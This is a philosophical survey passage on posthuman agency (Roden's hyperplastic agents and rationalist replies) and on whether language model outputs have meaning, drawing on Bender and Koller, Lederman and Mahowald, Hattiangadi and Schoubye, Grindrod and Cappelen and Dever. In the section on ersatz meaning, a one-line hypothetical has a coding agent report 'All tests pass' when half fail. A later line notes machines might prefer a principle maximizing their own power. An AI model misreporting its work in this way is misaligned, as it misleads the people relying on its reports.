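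### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

Many philosophers would accept that posthumans are possible and still expect to know something about them in advance. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines* (2017), Roden reconstructs their reasoning. Every agent must satisfy certain conditions, and any agent that knows it is an agent can work out what they are. We know we are agents, so we can work them out. Posthumans would be agents too, so we already know some of what they would be like. Roden calls this view bounded posthumanism. An unbounded posthumanist leaves the nature of posthuman agents for experience or engineering to settle.

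Someone can reject the bounded view and still accept that all agents have something in common. They need only doubt that we could find out what it is by thinking about ourselves.

### An agent that can change any part of itself

Roden's most extreme example is what he calls a hyperplastic agent. It can change any part of itself as finely as it likes without ceasing to be an agent or losing this ability. A person with unpleasant memories of the taste of milk might need hours of therapy to get rid of them. A hyperplastic agent would find the parts of its brain, or whatever it had instead, that connect milk with those memories, and disconnect them.

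Roden argued in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015) that nobody could understand such an agent by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He relied on Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, which holds that every mental event is also a physical event. When Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that Justin has been murdered, her seeing and her believing are both physical events, and strict physical laws connect them. But no strict law connects any kind of physical event with a particular belief. We decide what Helen believes by asking what makes the best sense of everything she says and does, and new evidence can always change our answer.

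The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A hyperplastic agent's mental states are also physical states, but no laws allow anyone to infer the mental states from a physical description.
2. The agent can alter any of its physical states.
3. By premise 1, it cannot infer what it would believe or want after a given alteration.
4. By premise 2, it cannot rely on generalisations from its past, because these held only while its structure stayed roughly the same.
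5. So it cannot use beliefs and desires to plan its alterations or to predict what it will do.
6. Anyone else who tries to predict what it will do, whether human or hyperplastic, has the same difficulty.
7. So nobody can interpret it by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

We normally assume that we will keep a belief until we find evidence against it. A hyperplastic agent could not assume this, because a change it made to itself might remove the belief regardless of the evidence.

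Roden took the first premise from Davidson without defending it, so the argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that, with enough knowledge, we could infer beliefs from the state of a brain. Davidson's theory also probably does not support the premise. Davidson denied that there are *strict* laws connecting the mental and the physical, but allowed rough generalisations. For example, an anaesthetist can be confident that a patient under a full dose is not making plans, even without a strict law relating doses to thoughts.

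Roden therefore needs the fourth step to show that a hyperplastic agent would not have even rough generalisations. But here he confuses what the agent *can* change with what it *does* change. The owner of a house can knock down any wall, but she still expects the kitchen to stay where it is because she has no plans to move it. An alteration might have unforeseen side effects, but the agent could guard against these by first altering a copy of itself and seeing how the copy behaved.

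The sixth step is even weaker. Davidson's interpreter relies on what a speaker says and does, so she does not need laws connecting brains with beliefs. She would fail only if the agent changed so quickly that her evidence was always out of date. The argument does show that an agent that constantly rebuilt itself in unpredictable ways would be impossible to interpret, but most agents that could rebuild themselves would have little reason to do it that way.

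Roden supposes that a hyperplastic agent would have what he calls an Agenda, rather than altering itself at random. The Agenda would include staying alive, staying hyperplastic and whatever else the agent was after. He argues that the agent could not state this Agenda in terms of beliefs and desires, and would have to use physical states that it could reliably predict. But if it chooses its actions to bring about those states, it has goals in the thin sense that Bostrom's thesis requires. Anyone who discovered the Agenda could also predict much of what the agent would do. So even if Roden's argument succeeds, we might still be able to understand the agent as having goals.

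### Whether such an agent would have beliefs

Roden holds that hyperplastic agents would have no use for talk about beliefs and would give it up, which he calls "instrumental elimination". He does not conclude that they would have no beliefs.

Roden is right to stop there. If a surgeon put a device in your head that let her change any of your beliefs whenever she liked, you could no longer be sure what you would believe tomorrow, but you would still believe today that Lima is in Peru. Roden's argument also seems to require that the agent have mental states, since otherwise it would have nothing to fail to infer.

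An interpretationist cannot so easily separate having beliefs from being interpretable. On Dennett's view, a hyperplastic agent would have no beliefs if nobody could predict it from the intentional stance. Davidson also held that anything we could not interpret is not thought, so he would have to say either that the agent is not a thinker or that Roden's argument is mistaken. A teleosemanticist, for whom content depends on history, could more easily accept that the agent has beliefs that nobody can identify.

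Roden's claims about interpretation varied. In 2013 he rejected the claim that humans could not, in principle, interpret posthumans, because it assumes that a fixed human nature limits what we can understand. He suggested that technology able to produce posthumans might also produce go-betweens who could think in both our way and theirs. By 2017 he held that creatures who rely on language could not interpret hyperplastic agents, but that something else might. In 2018 he conceded that much hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, and called the example "salutary not demonstrative". He meant it to make us less confident that our concepts apply to every possible agent.

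### What experience and social practice can tell us

Two kinds of philosopher have claimed to know conditions that any mind or agent must meet. One kind, phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, study the structure of experience from the inside. They held that we experience time as flowing into an open future, and that nobody could experience a world of objects without this flow. If they were right, any posthuman that experienced a world would also experience time this way.

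Roden answers that some experience is "dark", meaning that having it gives us little or no understanding of it. We can see differences between shades of colour that are so fine that we cannot remember them a moment later. Time seems to flow continuously, but to check whether it does, we would have to examine our experience in ever finer detail, and our attention and memory are too limited for that. We therefore cannot learn the structure of our own experience by introspection, let alone the structure that all experience must have.

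A phenomenologist could reply that she needs only a rough description of experience. To hear a tune, a listener must be aware in some way of the notes that have just passed, and this seems true whether or not experience is continuous. But it may be true only of how humans hear tunes. The darkness of our experience makes introspection a poor reason to think that posthuman experience would be the same as ours, though it does not show that the two would differ.

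Brandom explained meaning by social practice and did not rely on introspection, but he still had to explain how creatures without language could first come to treat things as correct or incorrect. In one of his examples, a doorkeeper lets in people with tickets. Brandom suggested that the doorkeeper entitles them to enter simply by being disposed to treat them differently from everyone else.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected that the doorkeeper's behaviour fits too many rules. The rule might be that ticket holders may enter, or that only people born within five miles may, and nobody from further away has come yet. It might also be that nobody may enter, and the doorkeeper keeps making mistakes. Saul Kripke had made the same point about arithmetic. If you have only ever added numbers below 57, your answers so far fit both addition and a rule that gives 5 for any larger numbers.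 Brandom had used Kripke's argument himself against those who identify rules with regularities in behaviour. He could not reply that the doorkeeper has a particular rule in mind, because he wanted to explain how anyone can have anything in mind.

One could say instead that the right rule is the one a competent interpreter would find. Roden's main objection is that the theory then depends on an interpreter it does not explain. Unless we know what sort of being can interpret, we do not know what sorts of practices or agents there could be. This is awkward for Brandom because he had made much the same complaint about Dennett. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden extends the objection to Ray Brassier, another philosopher who explains agency by rules. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests that Brandom's later work on Hegel contains the beginnings of a reply.

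The objection shows that Brandom's theory is incomplete, but not that there are agents outside all communities. Similarly, people's ignorance of genes did not show that children inherit nothing from their parents. Roden admits that theories based on interpretation may be true, and complains only that they explain too little. He mentions in passing a better reason to doubt that agency requires shared linguistic practices, which is that this requirement would exclude almost all animals.

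### The unrecognisable agent

In 2018 Roden extended his doubts to his own minimal notion of agency. Functional autonomy requires an agent to maintain itself, but it is hard to say what a hyperplastic agent would maintain. It need not keep the same boundary, temperature or parts, only its ability to change, so it does not maintain itself in any sense we know from biology.

He presents the problem as an argument between Scylla and Charybdis, two sea monsters from Greek myth. Scylla holds that hyperplastic agents are agents even though we could not recognise them as such, so the concept of agency applies to things that our criteria miss. Charybdis finds this absurd. She argues that a concept cannot apply to something if nobody can apply it to that thing, so hyperplastic beings that we could not recognise as agents are not agents.

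Roden thinks that Charybdis's view is unhelpful because it only tells us that agents are whatever our habits and practices lead us to call agents, and those habits and practices are a poor guide to a future that may not include us. But Scylla's view gives us no way to tell what is an agent. He concludes that no theory of agency could apply to all agents, so we have no criterion for deciding when a disconnection has occurred.

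Scylla's view isn't absurd in itself. A species that died out without leaving a fossil was still a species of animal, though nobody will ever recognise it as one. We can say this because we know what makes something an animal. If agents share nothing that makes them agents, it is hard to see why the hyperplastic being should count as one and the discarded phone should not. Roden also defines a hyperplastic agent as one that keeps its agency through every change, and we cannot understand this definition unless we already have some idea of what agency is.

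He would do better to claim only that we know some conditions that are *sufficient* for agency and none that are necessary. To be an agent, it may be enough for a thing to plan to bring about something it represents, or to keep itself alive, even if some agents do neither. This claim would still defeat bounded posthumanism without making the word "agent" meaningless.

Roden also argued that, since we could not judge the lives of posthumans before any existed, we have an interest in making some or becoming posthuman ourselves. But being unable to tell whether a mushroom is poisonous without eating it is not a good reason to eat it. Roden did consider the principle that we should avoid technologies that might do great harm. He replied that a very strict version would forbid almost any decision about technology, and that a milder version requires evidence we would not have until a disconnection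 was already close.

### Whether reason binds every intelligence

Other philosophers agreed with Roden that posthumans might have any sort of body, but thought that posthumans would have to answer to reasons. Wennemann (2013), in *Will the Posthuman Age be Postmoral?*, distinguishes the biological sense of "human", which refers to our species, from the moral sense, which refers to persons, who can give laws to themselves. He argues that everyone who is biologically human is also a person, but that a person need not be biologically human. The idea of a robot person involves no contradiction, but we do not know whether there could really be one, because we do not know how the brain produces the kind of consciousness that our agency requires.

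Wennemann also holds that a person must be able to reflect on the world as a member of a community. Roden takes this to imply that all posthuman agents would be social and would probably use language. But this follows only if every agent is a person, and Frankfurt's spider gives us reason to doubt that. Wennemann's conditions may well be right for persons without ruling out very strange agents.

In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, Wolfendale (2018) gives a reason to think that rationality is more than a peculiarity of our species. Animals, including humans, evolved to solve particular problems. We have a good practical sense of weight, for example, but it works only in the Earth's gravity. The concept of mass, which physicists define by its relations to force and acceleration, lets us work out how things would move on the Moon. Wolfendale thinks language makes this possible, because nothing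 limits in advance what may follow from a sentence or what it may be relevant to. He concludes that the same system of reasoning could take hold in "entirely alien somatic forms", or bodies quite unlike ours.

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014), treats the human as a "constructible hypothesis", something for us to revise rather than a fixed nature to protect. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014), he argues that reason arose from social practices but that only reason can assess or correct it. He concludes that anyone who accepts reason's authority must accept its conclusions, even if they leave little of what we now call human. He describes rational agency as "not personal, individual, or necessarily biological".

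A hyperplastic agent that revises itself needs some way to tell an improvement from a mistake, because otherwise it is only changing. Roden's Agenda would supply such a standard, so even his strangest agent seems to need norms. However, Negarestani requires public standards, which others can use to challenge the agent. It is less clear why an agent could not correct itself alone, as Weiss's solitary superdog seemed to do.

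The rationalists could add that agents who live together have a practical reason to be intelligible to one another. Nobody would lend anything to a being that might delete its intention to return it, so a hyperplastic agent that wanted to trade would have reason to leave some parts of itself unchanged. Many posthumans would therefore probably be interpretable, at least by their partners, but this argument does not apply to a posthuman that needed nobody.

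In *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), Vincent Le criticised Negarestani's account of mind and defended the philosopher Nick Land, an early influence on Negarestani. According to Negarestani's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), Le thinks that requiring any intelligence to share a language and a community is dogmatic humanism, and he expects superior intelligences to expose our idealisations better than arguments could. Negarestani replies that winning a competition does not make something right. This is true, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks we should give way to whatever is most powerful. But Le can accept it and still deny that every intelligence must take part in a practice of giving reasons.

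Negarestani also writes that "Intelligence that cannot be rendered intelligible is not intelligence." He explains that whatever claims authority over us must remain open to challenge and correction, though we need not understand everything about it in advance. He adds that we must not treat a machine as a tool if it can bind itself by norms. These are reasonable demands to make of anything that has power over others, but they do not limit what can exist, since a machine that nobody could question might still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

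## Words and contents without a human speaker, from 2020

Roden's posthumans are imaginary, but language models already write letters, programs and explanations that people read and act on. Since 2020, philosophers and linguists have disagreed about whether the words in these texts mean anything. This question is separate from whether models think, since the words on a printed page have meaning even though the page does not think.

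### The octopus

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how one castaway will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

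The octopus handles small talk well, because it has seen many similar exchanges. One day a bear attacks the remaining correspondent, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus could not help her, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. GPT-2, a language model of the time, produced nothing useful when they gave it the same request.

Bender and Koller took the meaning of an expression to be its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment has access only to the expressions. They concluded that a system trained only on text has nothing from which to learn meaning, much as Harnad's learner could not learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone.

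Bender and Koller's prediction about the bear was wrong, since today's models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Text evidently contains far more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. This does not refute their argument about meaning, because they held that even the octopus's successful small talk meant nothing to it. But the argument needs changes before it can apply to models also trained on images, or to coding agents, which receive the results of the programs they run.

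It also moves quickly from what the octopus understands to what the messages mean. If the octopus merely recorded an old message and sent it again, the message would still be in English and about whatever its author had written about, such as coconuts, even though the octopus understood none of it.

### Inheriting meaning from human authors

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models with libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already thought. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop a version of this view called "bibliotechnism". On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and their text can have only the meaning it inherits from human authors. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, for example, his name on the copy still refers to him, even though nobody meant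 to copy the page.

Models often write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying cannot fully explain how those sentences get their meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, like letters formed in sand by the wind. A second program takes a human sentence and swaps one name for another. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and therefore meaningful, though perhaps nobody has ever thought it. Unlike the random program, this one reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

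Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model's sentences inherit meaning if its words come from meaningful uses and the way it combines them depends on the intelligibility of its training text. Text is intelligible in their sense if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Grammar alone is not enough, because a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. As a rough test of whether the dependence holds, they point out that models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, while a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

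This explains new sentences made from old words well, but new names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for the person and state some facts. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if it was new, no human author had used it for him, so it had no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model makes a picture out of keyboard characters, names the picture's parts and then uses those names to describe it. Nobody can have referred to the parts before, because they did not exist.

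Lederman and Mahowald argue that the new names don't get their reference from the intentions of the model's makers or users. A maker's intentions can matter in other cases. A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker meant every reading to represent a temperature. But two teams might build the same model, one for conversation and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if the new names referred to anything only in the first case. A user may intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes, but Lederman and Mahowald answer that a random program might happen to produce the same request, and the name in the reply would still refer to Robespierre.

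That answer is not very secure. By Lederman and Mahowald's own account, a request assembled by a random program is like letters in the sand, and it is unclear whether the reply to a meaningless request is about anyone. The new name also has a simpler explanation. Kripke allowed that we can introduce a name by a description, for instance by calling the first person to buy a certain book "Alfred". If the other words in the text inherit their meanings, they describe Robespierre, and "Marion Starlight" could stand for whoever they describe. But on the usual theory someone must *intend* to introduce the name, so Lederman and Mahowald take new names to be some evidence that models have intentions.

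### Whether words need someone who means them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words mean nothing unless whatever produces them has the right intentions, and that models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for a small flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see the cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about it. Most of us would still say that her statement was false. Her hearers' reasonable interpretation would have made it true, so her intention seems to make her word refer to animals.

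Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all words, not just ambiguous ones, depend on intentions for their meaning, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages. In Canada, "boot" means something to wear, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. A speaker follows one convention rather than another because of what she believes the word means and what she wants to convey, though she need not be able to put these beliefs into words.

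Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack even unspoken intentions of this kind. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, many of which are not whole words. The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein structures, and nothing in its calculations marks the data as language. They also point out that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or sport.

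This last point is true only of the first step. As Jumbly Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the later layers of a model replace each word's list of numbers with one that depends on the surrounding words. "Bat" therefore gets a different representation in a sentence about caves than in a sentence about cricket. This means that models can distinguish the two uses, but it does not show that either representation is about bats or amounts to an intention.

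Other philosophers deny that a speaker needs specific intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model can refer to the mathematician Peano because it acquired his name from a community that uses the name for him. A student who has read one false sentence about Peano can refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Kripke himself required the student to intend to use the name as others do. Kripke did require this, but he took the condition from human cases, and the dispute is about whether it is essential.

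Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, but deny that models preserve meaning in the same way. If people had written the same texts in a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, training would have produced the same model, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also have produced the same marks, so by this test the photocopy would have no meaning either. Oscar's brain would also have been the same if the rivers around him had contained XYZ instead of water, and we do not infer that his word "water" means nothing.

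If model outputs are meaningless, we need to explain how people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that we treat the text as though a competent speaker had written it. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, we take "bat" to mean the animal because this reading is the most likely to teach us something. They call this ersatz meaning. It is a reasonable account of how we read such text, but it has the awkward consequence that if a coding agent prints "All tests pass" when half of them fail, we could complain that the sentence misled us, but not that it was false.

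### Histories and designers

Grindrod thinks a word's history can give it meaning without intentions. He doubts that training on prediction gives a model thoughts about the world. But language existed before any model did, and in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* he argues that a model's words can belong to that language even if the model has no thoughts.

Grindrod relies on Millikan, who thinks that words have proper functions, as hearts do. We keep using the word "rain", for example, because doing so has been useful to both speakers and hearers. Millikan calls this a stabilizing function. A new use of the word has this function because of its ancestry, whatever the speaker has in mind. An ant that traces the letters in the sand by chance has not copied them from anyone, so its trail lacks this ancestry. Grindrod argues that a model's word has it, because training makes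 the model sensitive to the conditions in which people use the word. The word's usefulness to people therefore helps to explain why the model printed it.

Grindrod denies that this is true of a much simpler program that chooses each word based only on the previous one. This denial is hard to justify, since that program also prints common phrases partly because people have found them useful. The difference seems to be one of degree.

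But his account handles the bat example well. English has two words spelled "bat", each with its own history. When a model answers a question about flying mammals, the word appears in the answer because of what people have written about animals, not what they have written about cricket. Millikan's theory may even cover "Marion Starlight". People have a practice of introducing names, which helps them keep track of individuals. A new name that a model produces in accordance with this practice could get its function from the practice, as an octopus's new skin pattern gets its function from the mechanism that produces it.

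Pronouns are more difficult. If a model writes that Sita saw Maya from a distance and that "she was wearing her red glasses", the history of the word "she" does not determine which of them was wearing the glasses. Grindrod mentions a proposal that later conversation can settle what an earlier word referred to. If it does not, we could say that this sentence has no definite meaning without saying that all of the model's sentences are meaningless.

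Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, appeals instead to the intentions of the people who design models. He rejects Steffen Koch's suggestion that a model joins the chain of speakers leading back to the bearer of a name. Wheeler says that training uses texts only as data about which words follow which, and that someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books isn't taking part in the philosophical discussion. But the designers of ChatGPT meant it to produce true and relevant sentences, and it does so when it works as they intended. In the same way, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it intends nothing. Wheeler accepts that if an exact copy of the model arose by accident, its sentences would be neither true nor false.

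The comparison with counting isn't entirely fair, since we learn nothing about Kant's views by counting how often he wrote "and", while a trained model can summarise them. Wheeler's own proposal fits chatbots well, but it implies that the same model would produce meaningless text if its makers had wanted it only to measure probabilities, a consequence Lederman and Mahowald found odd. Grindrod's account avoids this and depends less on people in the long run. If machines kept writing to one another after the last human had died, and their words remained useful to the machines that received them, those words would acquire new histories in which people played no part.

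### Lucie's credit score

All these arguments concern outputs that look like sentences in a human language. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever wanted a theory that would also apply to other outputs. The main example in *Making AI Intelligible* is an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit. Lucie applies for a mortgage. The network takes in about 100,000 numbers describing her finances and social media use, and outputs 550. The bank turns her down as a high risk. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections and every step of the calculation, but none of this answers her question.

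Cappelen and Dever think the content of an AI system's output depends on facts outside the network, such as the system's history and surroundings, just as a banknote's value depends on what people do with it and not on its molecules. Externalists hold a similar view about human thought, but Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories contain too much that is peculiar to human beings. Kripke's theory, for example, relies on acts of naming and on speakers' intentions, but SmartCredit has never named anything and has no intentions about how to use a word.

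They therefore look for something in the machine's past that does the same job as naming, a method they call "anthropocentric abstraction". Abstracting too little excludes machines for irrelevant reasons, while abstracting too much leaves us with the true but useless claim that content depends on something outside the system.

SmartCredit's programmers collected past cases, labelled each one "high risk" or "low risk", and trained the network by scoring how well its outputs matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because the programmers scored them against the property of being high risk during training.

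This is plausible, but mistakes in the labelling bring back the problem of error. Suppose a programmer has wrongly labelled three people, A, B and C, as high risks. The label now fits the description "high risk or one of A, B and C", so we need a reason to say that the output means just "high risk". We could appeal to what the programmer meant by the label, but then a human intention would again be the source of the content.

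The scoring method also matters. SmartCredit gives each applicant a probability, *p*, of being high risk. For an applicant who is in fact high risk, the Brier score is (1 − *p*)² + (0 − (1 − *p*))², and the log score is −log₁₀ *p*. A lower score is better on both.

| Probability given to "high risk" | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.9960 | 3 |

The more extreme mistake raises the Brier score by less than 2 per cent but the log score by 50 per cent. A network trained on log scores is therefore more likely to avoid extreme mistakes.

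Suppose that SmartCredit tends to make extreme mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. On one possible theory, its output is about the simplest property that gives it a reliably low Brier score. Another possible theory uses the log score instead. Cappelen and Dever imagine that the output means that someone is a high risk on the first theory, and that someone is either a bitcoin speculator or a high risk on the second. Both theories are versions of externalism, so we can't choose between them on the basis of externalism alone.

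*Making AI Intelligible* chooses between them by adapting an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In one example, Alex believes he can read people's characters in their faces. He looks at Bea and ascribes three traits to her, none of which she has. By coincidence, a stranger in New Zealand has all three. If we interpreted Alex so as to make as many of his beliefs true as possible, we would take his "she" to refer to the stranger. Williamson suggests crediting people with as much *knowledge* as possible instead. Alex knows nothing about the stranger, but he knows that Bea is in front of him, so "she" refers to Bea. Cappelen and Dever apply this principle to the interpreter's knowledge instead, because they think we ascribe content to AI systems mainly to learn from them.

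So the theory is no longer modelled on people, but people now judge what the output means. If few applicants speculate in bitcoin, the bank may learn more by taking the output to mean "high risk". If many do, this reading makes too many of the verdicts false, and the wider reading may be better. The output of the same network, with the same training, could then mean different things in two towns. Dennett would have accepted this, since he thought the same of his vending machine. But it would be strange if the verdict on Lucie could change its meaning because speculators had moved into the area. It seems better to say, as Papineau did about the frog, that nothing settles which of the two properties the output is about.

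Lederman and Mahowald object that theories based on what an interpreter can learn attribute meaning too readily. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like the English word "rain". We could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog would not be using an English word. Cappelen and Dever can answer that their principle helps us choose between theories of how content is fixed, and that no sensible theory makes the frog a speaker of English. The croak might still mean rain in the way a vervet monkey's call means there is an eagle.

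The output must also be about Lucie. To explain how it can be, Cappelen and Dever borrow Gareth Evans's idea that a body of information is about its dominant source, even if much of it is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a language model encodes every "Muhammad" in the same way, so its output about the credit score of a customer called Muhammad might refer to a famous boxer instead. One could reply that the relevant source is that of the customer's file, not of everything the model has processed about people with his name.

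### Contents we do not have

A theory that covers both people and machines may not always be possible. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that AI systems could have contents that no human has. Suppose that people in a community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, court rulings and traffic data, and finds that the crucial factor is something certain hospital patients share with a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. This factor might be a disease without a name, but it might also fit none of our categories.

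In that case we would at least know that the system was sorting things by whether they have the factor. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that makes maps and is free to improve its methods. It might come to combine distances, times and political relations in ways so unfamiliar that we could not recognise the results as maps. Even GPT-3's English sentences, if they meant anything, might not have meant what the same sentences mean when we use them.

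Davidson thought we could not make sense of the idea of speech that is meaningful but untranslatable. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise a system's activity as intelligent and still find that none of our categories matches the ones it uses. They suggest two ways to make progress without a translation.

One is bridging, or finding a content of our own that is close enough or does a similar job. A description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows. "Ouch" expresses pain without being true or false, while "I am in pain" reports it. Someone whose language contained only reports could make good sense of our "ouch" by treating it as a report, even though the two differ in meaning.

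The other is integration, in which we learn to use the alien content ourselves. We might introduce a word, "gloobish", for the feature that makes the system's red light flash. If "gloobish" just means "having whatever feature makes the red light flash", we have gained little. Inventing a word that means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek would likewise bring us no closer to understanding Greek. We want "gloobish" to stand for the feature itself, as "arthritis" stands for arthritis when Burge's patient uses the word and defers to his doctor.

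It is unclear whether we can defer to a machine in this way. If the contents of its states depend on causal contact with other users of the same language, we could perhaps acquire them by interacting with the machine for long enough. But if they depend on conventions of truthfulness and trust, we may be unable to acquire them, because machines may be unable to take part in such conventions. We therefore need to know what gives the machine's states their content to know whether integration can succeed.

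A metasemantics is a theory of what gives words or states their content. Cappelen and Dever argue that a machine's metasemantics could be alien too. Kripke's account is true of our names partly because we give a name's history more weight than the descriptions we associate with it, and another community might do the opposite. Machines could differ from us even more. What GPT-3 meant by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores pages.

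### The talking pet rock

Once we allow this, we need some way to rule out absurd proposals. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions and does not belong to any chain of speakers. Alex answers that these are only the *human* ways of having content, that a rock has content by having quartz crystals in certain places, and that this rock has a cluster on its upper left.

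Alex's reply is plainly bad, but it has the same form as the suggestion about Common Crawl. Cappelen and Dever explain the difference by comparing content with a recession. In our economy, a recession may consist partly in high unemployment. Creatures with no jobs or banks could still have recessions if they lived by barter and their trade slowed. But a recession could not consist in their all needing haircuts, because a recession is a slowing of economic growth, and haircuts have nothing to do with that.

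If contents are conditions under which something is true, whatever fixes them must explain why a state is true in some situations and false in others. People react differently to snow and to sunshine, which could help to explain why one of their words is true only when it snows. The rock's crystals stay in place whatever the weather, so their arrangement offers no such explanation. We can therefore reject Alex's theory without requiring rocks to be like people.

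This answer is less helpful if alien contents do not have truth conditions. In such cases Cappelen and Dever look to what content is *for*. Suppose a system guides the world economy, and someone tells us that the contents of its outputs are probabilities over strategies in certain games. The outputs are supposed to get these contents from the simulated games the system plays, together with the reactions of stock markets. We might accept that the outputs are related to the strategies in this way and still wonder why the strategies should count as contents. In people, content lets us assess whether an action or a change of mind is rational. If ascribing these strategies to the system lets us assess how well it guides the economy and prepares itself to do so, they play a similar role, which is a reason to call them contents.

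### Eklund's response

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund agrees that a theory of meaning should apply to more than human languages, but he questions much of this argument. Even if other communities could use names differently from us, externalism might still be a necessary truth. Perhaps nothing can have thoughts without the right relations to its surroundings, even if those relations vary from one kind of thinker to another.

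Eklund also thinks that Cappelen and Dever do not need AI to show that existing theories are too narrow. Swampman already shows that a theory based on evolutionary history leaves out some possible thinkers. Swampman is a better example than a language model because he is so like us that it is hard to deny he has thoughts, whereas it is easy to say that ascribing thoughts to a model is only a convenient way of talking. This will not persuade Millikan, who denies that Swampman has any thoughts. But Eklund is right that a machine is not a clear counterexample to a theory if it is unclear whether the machine has any content.

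Eklund distinguishes three things that Cappelen and Dever call alien. The mildest is an unfamiliar category, such as Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are either green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before then. A machine might use many categories this odd, but its words for them would still be predicates, like "green". The other two are differences in structure, and Eklund reserves the term "alien" for these. A language might have sentences that contain nothing like our names and predicates, or it might describe the world without sentences that are true or false.

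It can be hard to tell whether a language is alien in this sense. A language could look alien because it contains the sentence "Socrates Plato", which has two names and no verb. But if, by convention, putting two names together means that they name the same person, the sentence just means that Socrates is Plato. A language could also look familiar and yet be alien. Gabe Dupre argues that deep learning uses general learning methods, while people rely on innate structures specific to language. If he is right, a model's English sentences might look the same as ours but have a different underlying structure. Eklund treats this as speculation. He thinks it more significant that if such a system developed its own language, we would have no reason to expect that language to have the structure of a human one.

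### Whose purposes content serves

If a machine's contents were alien in this way, we could recognise them as contents only by what they were for. Cappelen and Dever admit that what content is for, in our case, depends on the sort of creatures we are. We perceive things, keep track of particular objects and exchange information with one another. A lion does much of this, but the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* may do none of it. If we shared no such purposes with a machine, they suggest, we could ask what explains those purposes and look for something shared there. If that failed, we could ask what explains the explanation, and they see no limit to how often we might have to repeat this.

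Eklund doubts that there are endless levels of this kind. He suggests that the principle of maximizing knowledge is a very general theory of what fixes meaning, and that narrower theories, such as one for human names, follow from it in particular cases. This seems right, and it means that if the general theory refers to human purposes, we cannot avoid those purposes by moving up a level.

But content does not serve only human purposes. The bank, not SmartCredit, uses the number 550, so we naturally have to mention the bank's interests to explain what the number means. If nobody were left to learn anything from SmartCredit, Cappelen and Dever's principle would give its outputs no content, unless other machines interpreted them instead. *Making AI Intelligible* allows for this, and adds that machines might prefer a principle that maximized their own power.

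A coding agent may record that a test has failed and later use this record to decide which part of the program to repair. Unlike the crystals in the pet rock, the record helps the agent fit its actions to how things are, whether or not a person ever reads it. Frogs use the states of their visual systems for the same purpose, so it is not unique to humans. This purpose may not determine content precisely, since it leaves open whether the frog's state is about flies or food. But it gives us a reason to treat some of a machine's states as having content even when they are of no use to us.

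## Whether AI systems have beliefs, desires and goals, 2023 to 2026

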